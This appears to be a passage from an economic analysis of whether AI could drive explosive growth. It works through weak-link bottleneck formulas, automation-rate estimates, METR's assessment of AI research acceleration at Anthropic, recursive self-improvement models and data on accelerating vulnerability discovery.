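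The last column rises surprisingly slowly, mainly because hardware research has a weight of 5. That weight deserves more doubt than it usually gets. The β of 0.2 changes little under different adjustments for researchers' pay, but it comes from data that end in 2014, and transistors can't shrink forever. Bloom and colleagues get a β of 0.3 when they measure the chip industry's productivity instead of counting transistors. That raises the 13% threshold to 17%, and a β of 1 would raise it to 28%.

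Chip research also takes time to raise productivity. Bloom and colleagues assume a five-year delay between research spending and its effect on the industry's productivity, but the condition includes no delays. Unless AI shortened that delay, a six-year explosion would be long enough for barely one round of the loop through better chips.

### Whether acceleration spreads

The condition can hold for the economy even if most sectors contribute nothing to meeting it. If machines did all software research and 5% of hardware research, with no automation anywhere else, the sum would be 1.25 using the original values. Software and chips would accelerate together, while farms, courts and schools could continue as before.

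How long that could last depends on what determines the automated share, which Davidson and colleagues take as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this share as depending on data. In the model, people and machines generate data about a task by doing it, as when a law firm handles cases. Firms use the data to train AI, the AI takes over more of the task, and the extra work produces more data.

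How far automation spreads next depends on how useful the data are for other tasks. Records of programmers at work can teach an AI a lot about programming but very little about lifting a patient out of bed. Farboodi and colleagues show that an economy can then split into a core and a periphery. The core is a group of tasks whose data help automate one another, and firms soon automate all of them. The periphery gets little useful data from the core, so people keep doing most of the work there.

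Machines' success in the core can delay their adoption in the periphery. The better they become at core tasks, the more firms earn by using them there, and the less reason firms have to try them elsewhere. This delay would occur even if no law or union blocked adoption, so it can explain why some sectors in a scenario are slow despite having no obvious barrier.

In the model, the split is temporary if a chain of related tasks connects the core to everything else. Data on programming might help with spreadsheets, data on spreadsheets with bookkeeping, and so on, until automation reaches tasks that have nothing to do with programming. The process slows over time, though, because with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. If it fell with the square root of time and stood at 10% after 10 years, it would still be 5% after 40 years and 2.5% after 160.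 People would keep those tasks, even the ones machines could do, because human labor would be cheaper.

If data from one task don't help automate any other, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When tasks can't easily replace each other, the economy still needs the lagging ones, so firms keep doing them, collect data, and eventually automate them. If they can, firms can concentrate on the tasks with plenty of data and may never automate the rest.

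In Farboodi and colleagues' model, growth is still explosive once firms can reinvest in more machines, even with weak links. The model therefore supports a lag between sectors more than a permanent divide. It is theoretical and has no estimates for real sectors, so it can't be used to judge whether the lag would last three years or thirty. When tasks are weak links, firms in the model put too few machines into tasks with little data, because they ignore the value of that data to everyone else. A government or a large company could shorten the lag by deliberately collecting the data. A scenario that keeps a sector in the periphery for decades should include a reason why nobody collects it.

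### What a sector's research consumes

We can estimate f for a sector by listing what its research uses, such as thinking, computing power, laboratory work, volunteers, data and waiting time, and marking the items that AI progress makes more plentiful. Their share of the research, weighted by how much each item contributes to results, gives a rough value for f. Weighting by hours worked can be misleading. For example, if AI writes all the reports in a laboratory where experiments determine the pace, f is still small.

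The next step is to divide β by f. If the number of human researchers stays constant, the result is how many times effective computing power must double for the sector's technology to double once.

| Field | β | Doublings needed if AI does 20% of the research | Doublings needed if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Software | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Economy as a whole | 3.1 | 16 | 3 |
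| Corn | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 36 | 5 to 7 |

If AI did a fifth of the research on corn, computing power would have to rise several millionfold to double yields once. Faster growth in computing would still mean faster growth in yields, so corn would mathematically share the growth curve, but the effect might be too small for farmers to notice. If AI did all the research, a few dozen times as much computing power could be enough to double yields at the lower β. The share of research that is automated therefore matters at least as much as β, and unlike β, it can change quickly.

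The final test is whether a sector's progress speeds up its own research. Better chips expand the computing power that every automated research field uses, including chip research. Better corn adds a little to output and almost nothing to computing power, so any sustained acceleration in corn research has to start in another sector. A scenario in which corn yields take off therefore needs evidence that computing power will keep accelerating for long enough and that AI can take over most of the breeding work. Extra computing power also doesn't increase the number of growing seasons in a year, so breeders would still have to wait for plants to grow.

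## Working out how far slow tasks hold back the rest

Cheap computing can't shorten a growing season. Most sectors have slow tasks like this, and a few can hold back everything else. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, modelled AI as a continuation of past automation and warned that bottlenecks could limit its effect on growth. It also noted that growth could still explode if AI took over all the work in both production and research.

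Jones and Tonetti quantify the bottlenecks using only σ and the cost share s, which here is the fraction of total spending that goes to the tasks AI speeds up.

### The weak-link formula

We split all tasks into those that AI speeds up and the rest. F is the output of the fast tasks, R the output of the rest, and Y total output. Let p = (1−σ)/σ, which is positive whenever σ is below 1.

1. Total output depends on both groups: 1/Y^p = a/F^p + b/R^p, where a and b are fixed weights. If either F or R is small, its term is large and Y has to be small, which is what makes the tasks weak links.
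2. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the right-hand side. The fast tasks therefore contribute s/Y^p and the rest (1−s)/Y^p.
3. Suppose AI makes the fast tasks infinitely productive while R stays the same. The term with F drops to zero, which leaves 1/Y_new^p = (1−s)/Y^p.
4. Rearranging gives Y_new/Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/p). Since 1/p is σ/(1−σ), output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

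Software's share of American GDP, s, is about 2%, so 1/(1−s) is about 1.02. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software would add about 2% to GDP. If σ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.43, and the gain would be about 0.9%.

Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up a much larger share of GDP. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. With s at one third and σ at 0.3, GDP rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19%. With σ at 0.75, the exponent is 3 and GDP more than triples.

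| Share of spending on the tasks AI perfects | GDP multiplied by, at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The March 2026 draft of the paper uses a σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti have since lowered it to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes their conclusions. Jones also seems to use 0.2 in his own essay. Conversable Economist reports his calculation that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19% if it made up half of all inputs, which matches the formula's result at 0.2.

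At a σ of 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive work would add 14% to GDP, and increasing it further, even without limit, would add only another 5 points. How good AI becomes at cognitive work therefore matters less for GDP than which other tasks it can do.

The gains also come mostly at the end. At a σ of 0.3, perfecting the first half of the economy multiplies output by 1.35, and going from half to 95% multiplies it by another 2.7. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

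### What the formula holds fixed

Economists measure σ and cost shares in an economy that changes by a few percent a year, but the formula applies them to tasks that become free. Most estimates of how easily machines replace workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ, since firms in the data could also respond by automating more tasks. Their reasoning is sound for small changes, but no economy has yet had free cognitive work. If one did, much would depend on σ, as the table shows.

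Cost shares have a similar problem. The 2% for software covers its current uses at current prices. If software became good enough to run an office, it would also take over tasks whose cost the accounts now record as wages. The software result therefore applies to perfecting today's software, and a scenario about AI needs a larger share that includes those wages.

The formula also leaves R unchanged, which assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing in their new jobs. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of people doing those tasks would double, and GDP would rise by 48% instead of 19%. That is too optimistic for the first few years, because a lawyer can't rewire a house without training, but over a decade or two many people would move.

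A single sector can adjust more easily than the whole economy because it can hire from outside. If a laboratory keeps the same budget and spends all its savings on the remaining tasks, its output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)). With a third of its costs gone (s = 1/3) and σ at 0.3, output rises by 78%.

Claims like Amodei's tenfold speed-up in biology depend heavily on whether a laboratory can spend its savings on more of the slow tasks. If the remaining tasks are held fixed, AI would have to perfect tasks that make up 99.5% of the laboratory's costs to raise its output tenfold. If the savings can go to the slow tasks, 80% is enough. Money can buy more technicians and microscopes but can't make cells divide faster, so it helps to ask whether a laboratory can run more of each slow step in parallel.

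Nobody has a reliable σ for research either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily researchers' thinking and computing power replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The paper fitted two versions of the production equation to data from 2014 to 2024 and got diverging results. A scenario author who picks a σ for biology or chip design is therefore guessing, and should show the result for at least two values.

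### What automation contributed in the past

The formula takes the set of automated tasks as given, but that set has grown a great deal over the decades. To measure how much this growth mattered, Jones and Tonetti began with official US industry accounts, which record each industry's output, capital and labour. They looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. Total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

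The accounts don't show which tasks machines took over, so the two economists used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle. They then had it estimate how far each task had been automated at different dates, and averaged the estimates.

By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. This means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year on average. In computer manufacturing, this automation rate was above 4%.

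A firm gains almost nothing on the day it automates a task, because it switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker improves little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

They then estimated that if machines had improved just as fast, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become so cheap that their owners' share of income fell from over a third to almost nothing, while people would still have done the other two thirds of tasks at nearly their old speed. For industries where the data start in 1987, the loss is 50% in retail and software and 57% in car making, but only 20% in computers.

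The 87% estimate is uncertain. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean productivity had shrunk. The revised σ of 0.2 would put it between 57% and 87% if nothing else in the method changed. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, the loss was "essentially all" of the growth.

ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. If the true automation rate were half as high as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. They plan to repeat the queries many times to get a margin of error.

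Another weakness is that Jones and Tonetti's instructions to ChatGPT for the car industry required every task on the list to exist both in 1950 and today. This keeps the comparison consistent, but leaves out tasks that a new method made unnecessary, as digital cameras did with developing film. The model can include new ways of doing the same task. Their example is tilling the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. But an economy can also escape a bottleneck by dropping the task, and their measurements would miss that.

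### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti model the future by adding the feedback loop between output and research to the weak links. They also let better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model at two speeds.

If machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950, growth rises very slowly. In the March draft, it goes from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075; the figure is 2.6% in the slides Jones presented in May 2026. People in 2060 are only 13% richer in the March draft than if growth had stayed at 2%.

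In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the revised paper, and just under 10% in the March draft. By then, incomes are about three times what steady 2% growth would have produced. In the March draft, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

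The dates in the faster version are only illustrative, because its growth starts at 4.7% a year, more than twice the actual American rate. The version is better evidence of how weak links slow growth. Even with computer-like progress everywhere, the explosion takes about 40 years, because people keep doing some of the essential tasks for most of that time.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all machines together, so it can't represent AI research speeding up AI in particular. Its parameters come from decades when AI hardly mattered, and Coey doubts that they will stay the same if AI helps scientists search earlier work and choose better experiments. This seems right, so the slow version shows what happens if AI turns out to be like earlier machines, and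 isn't a forecast of what AI will do.

Coey also expects firms to direct their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards would be greatest. Jones supports him on the rewards, describing weak links in his slides as the source of scarcity and high returns. But firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and the measured automation rate of 1.7% already includes whatever they achieved. Coey's point changes the result only if AI makes research on bottlenecks more successful, not just more attractive.

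Coey suggests adding to the model "digital workers" whose number grows with investment. In the equations, they would be one more kind of machine, so they would relieve a shortage of people only in tasks that earlier machines couldn't do. Coey himself says that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

### Three end states

Machines might eventually do every task, people might always keep some, or the share that people do might shrink towards zero without reaching it. These three cases lead to very different economies.

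If machines take over every task by some date, human labour stops being a bottleneck. Output then depends only on machines, which can build more machines and keep improving, so growth explodes.

If people always do some tasks themselves, growth eventually slows to the rate at which they get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks that people will probably still do for decades include helping a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. The economy would still be richer, as the 95% row of the table shows, but the gain would happen only once.

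When the human share shrinks without reaching zero, the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. As a rough test in the model, growth explodes if the automation rate divided by 1−σ, plus the 0.5% by which people improve, exceeds the initial growth of total output, about 3% a year. At a σ of 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7% gives 2.9%, just below that threshold, while the computer industry's 4% gives 6.2%, well above it.

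Below the line, growth can still become very fast. In the March draft, growth in the private-business version approaches 19% a year, but extremely slowly. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, the human share also shrinks towards zero, yet growth is explosive. A shrinking share of human tasks therefore implies neither slow growth nor an explosion.

We can't predict the end state from current growth figures, because the three paths in the slower simulation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Jones and Tonetti chose the fraction of tasks that machines never do (3% in one version) to illustrate the possibilities, and didn't estimate it from data. Even if people will always be needed somewhere in the very long run, we can infer little from that alone about the next twenty years.

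### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The 13% threshold for explosive growth in the previous section depends on a σ of 1, which rules out bottlenecks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* and call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. They reply to Jones and Tonetti that fast enough automation can offset the drag from the tasks that people still do.

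Slow tasks hold back the rest because the share of spending that goes to the fast-improving tasks falls. Suppose that machines do tasks worth a third of all spending and σ is 0.3. When the output of those tasks doubles relative to the rest, they become so cheap that their share of spending falls to 9%. Further improvements in them then matter much less, and the feedback loop weakens. To bring the share back to a third, machines would have to take over further tasks worth 24% of all spending, and do something similar after every doubling.

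Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist and that automation relieves them, but they disagree about the automation rate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as machines' share of income is stable, income per person grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1−σ, plus the 0.5% by which people improve. The table applies this formula to several automation rates. It omits a small negative term that lowered growth in the past and that fades in the simulations.

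| Automation rate per year | Years until half the remaining human tasks are gone | Growth at σ = 0.2 | Growth at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 | 13% | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 26% | 29% |

A constant automation rate, however high, gives only exponential growth. For superexponential growth, automation would have to take over half of people's remaining tasks in seven years, say, then half of the rest in four, then half of what is left in two. The remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest, so a scenario with accelerating growth needs a reason why the hardest tasks would be automated fastest.

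Bayesian Investor thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. He expects that by around 2030 robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person, and AI will outperform people at any kindergarten-style tasks that growth requires. On this view, machines take over most of the remaining hard-to-automate tasks at once rather than one at a time. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

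His reasoning is consistent, but the evidence for it comes mainly from cognitive work. He points to the trend in METR's time horizons and asserts that it extends to physical work, where he sees hardware engineering as the main constraint. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which he still counts as an example of gradual change more than twenty years after driverless vehicles competed in DARPA's 2005 race. One could reply that self-driving cars had to wait for general-purpose learning, which is now available. How quickly robots spread over the next few years will be a good test of that reply.

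Bayesian Investor also argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour no longer limits growth, but this goes too far because the formula applies to any scarce input. He himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030. If machines did all the work but the energy supply could grow by only a fixed percentage each year, a low σ would hold economic growth close to that percentage, just as it would if workers were scarce.

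Official statistics offer a partial check on whether automation is outpacing the drag from slow tasks. If machines improve while automation stalls, the share of income going to machine owners should fall, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model when they freeze automation in 1950. Instead, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. This suggests automation has outpaced the drag so far, although the share can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

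The automation rate is more informative, and anyone can estimate it for a single sector by listing the tasks people do there and counting how many of those tasks machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti's series for private business ends in 2023, and those for most other industries end in 2017, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

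## AI research, software and mathematics, where results can be checked quickly

Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show whether recent AI has sped up any sector. AI research is the natural place to look first because every fast scenario starts there. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI.

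### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on "well-specified tasks". METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

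The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is larger than the interval, which covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it is.

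METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 when the total multiplier is 1.9 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and by about 1.3 when the total is 1.4.

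Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement, and the METR team didn't fully agree among themselves.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

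### Testing for a rising growth rate

A pace multiplier of 2 doesn't show that growth is superexponential. In the past, the index rose in roughly a straight line while the length of tasks AI could do grew exponentially, so a steeper straight line suggests a faster exponential. Growth would be superexponential only if the line kept bending upwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a method that works for any series:

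1. Fit several rival curves to the early part of the data. Epoch AI used eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.
2. Use each curve to predict the next six months, which it hasn't seen, and measure the error.
3. Add one data point, fit the curves again and repeat until the data run out. The curve with the smallest average error wins.
4. Leave out each data point in turn to see whether a different curve would win.

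A flexible curve can bend to fit noise in past data, which makes its predictions worse. Testing curves on unseen data therefore penalises those that accelerate only to fit noise.

Epoch AI applied the method to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its general index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to earlier models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several curves with a continually rising growth rate did nearly as well, so the data to April 2026 fit a single shift to a faster exponential but don't rule out superexponential growth.

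The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. An acceleration would also be hard to detect, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

With few data points, a one-time jump can look like acceleration. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If its pace doubles, it gains 15 points in the next six months. It also gains 15 points in six months if one unusually good model adds 7.5 points at once and the old pace then resumes. The difference shows only later. After a year, the index has gained 30 points in the first case and 22.5 in the second.

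METR's estimate has this problem too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no other change of pace. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a jump with no change in slope much less likely. But a forum user who replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. With or without a jump, the slope went up once, and there are too few models to tell whether it is still rising.

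Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an AI's ability improved steadily, its time horizon would grow quickly through the first range and then more slowly. Time horizons passed through that range around 2024 and kept doubling quickly afterwards, which is mild evidence that the underlying ability accelerated.

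### What "well-specified" leaves out

A well-specified task is one that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes is well specified, but choosing a research direction is not, because nobody can grade the choice until long afterwards. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can check for success. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on tasks that are easiest to measure.

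*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its tests in November. One task was to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR now rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago, so judgement is improving too.

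In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that forecasters project from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google measured. If the gap stayed at about five doublings, messy work would follow the same curve about 20 months later, assuming one doubling every four months. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections did. Four months is a short record, but if the pattern lasts, real research is on a slower curve than the benchmarks and will fall further behind.

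### From a doubled pace to a forecast

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They also wrote 8 times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two sets of figures can fit together:

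1. Better models come from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in thinking has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
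3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need a larger speed-up just to keep the new pace, perhaps about 10 times.

The result is close to what the staff reported, but it depends heavily on the second step. Ho and Whitfill give thinking a weight of only a third, which turns the square into a cube and the range into 8 to 27 times. The calculation also assumes a σ of 1. If thinking made up half of research spending and σ were 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that even unlimited thinking would only double research output, which is less than the 2.5 to 3 times in the first step. So if AI has doubled the pace, experiments must limit research less than those values imply, perhaps because AI also helps researchers run better experiments.

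Cotra calculates that if each improvement speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues accept that METR's report implies a factor of 1.7, and they use several methods to forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

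| What the forecast extends | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of their speed-up, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Simulated futures in which AI's pace multiplier is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods all rely on figures from one company, so they agree more closely than their evidence justifies. The third, for example, extends data from Anthropic, which estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. That share can't keep growing at the same rate for long, and the last tasks to be handed over may be those that need the most judgement.

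The February date has a different weakness. Lifland and colleagues kept only those of their earlier simulations that matched the 1.7. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total of 1.3, which would make AI's part about 1.2, and the simulations that matched that figure would give later dates. The 4% could mean that the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement a little.

When Lifland and colleagues also required AI's multiplier to be 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Still, a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is the most direct evidence so far that the multiplier is increasing, as superexponential growth requires. Both numbers are rough estimates, though, and measurements would be much stronger evidence.

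### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Anthropic sped up while adding staff and computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with both held fixed, which is much harder.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the loop has to be for the acceleration to sustain itself. In the paper's model, this happens if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the help from more capable AI and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

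Current data imply that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

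On dprkay's graph, Anthropic's index has recently risen by 29 points a year. Even if the staff had gone from no speed-up to a 12-fold speed-up within that year, each point would have added only roughly 9% to their speed, since 1.09 to the power of 29 is about 12. If a point means the same on both indices, the doubling that METR found is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain itself.

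In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that 1.7 times stronger would be enough. Naam's chart cites their model, so most of the dispute is about the numbers that go into it. One of his arguments was that nobody was seeing runaway acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR's assessment, which weakens that argument without refuting it. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

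*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Tadepalli (2026), explains why measuring the loop as a whole isn't enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks, so each gets less computing power.

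Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each:

- efficiency return = λη/β
- capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

As before, β measures how sharply ideas become harder to find, and λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Growth explodes only if both returns are above 1.

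The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency value is lower than the capability value in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten. Growth explodes in 49% of all the simulations, in 85% of the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

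Superexponential growth can start slowly. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of all the research done so far eventually raises the growth rate by about 5%, so the growth rate would take about 14 such doublings to double. AI research could therefore take off within months only if the return were well above 1.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, so Naam's criticism of them applies to it too. The estimate has some room for error, because capability would grow too slowly only if task lengths in real research grew less than about 30% as fast as on benchmarks.

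Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. This may be the most serious omission, because algorithmic progress has so far depended on ever more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could slow its growth. Running AI systems as researchers also costs money, and few budgets could keep up if that cost kept rising as fast as it has for OpenAI's heaviest users. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in a single summer.

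High-quality data could run short too, though Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress makes better use of the data developers already have. AI's limited research judgement looks like the more immediate problem. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

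*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most important evidence against Naam, but Anthropic redacted the details. Unless laws or voluntary pauses slow the work, a further speed-up over the next year seems likely, but there is about an even chance that AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

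### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI is speeding up research, fields outside the AI companies should be making more discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects public records up to early August 2026 and looks for changes in the pace of discovery. The clearest change is in security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. The last column of the table below converts the part-year counts into yearly rates.

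| Software | Vulnerabilities reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over the internet) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 |

AI accounts for most of the increase in reported flaws in cURL and OpenSSL. Only about 1% of Microsoft's 2026 reports credit AI, though reports don't always name the tools used. In cURL, the share of low-severity flaws fell from 7 of 9 (78%) to 22 of 36 (61%), so the new flaws aren't all trivial.

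The rise in discovered vulnerabilities hasn't yet led to a similar rise in attacks. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose by 10%. Attacks often come months or years after a report, so the gap may close.

METR looked at seven long-running records of progress in optimisation, including the speed of commercial planning software, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best theoretical method for multiplying large matrices. None clearly accelerated. Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its recent gains are no larger.

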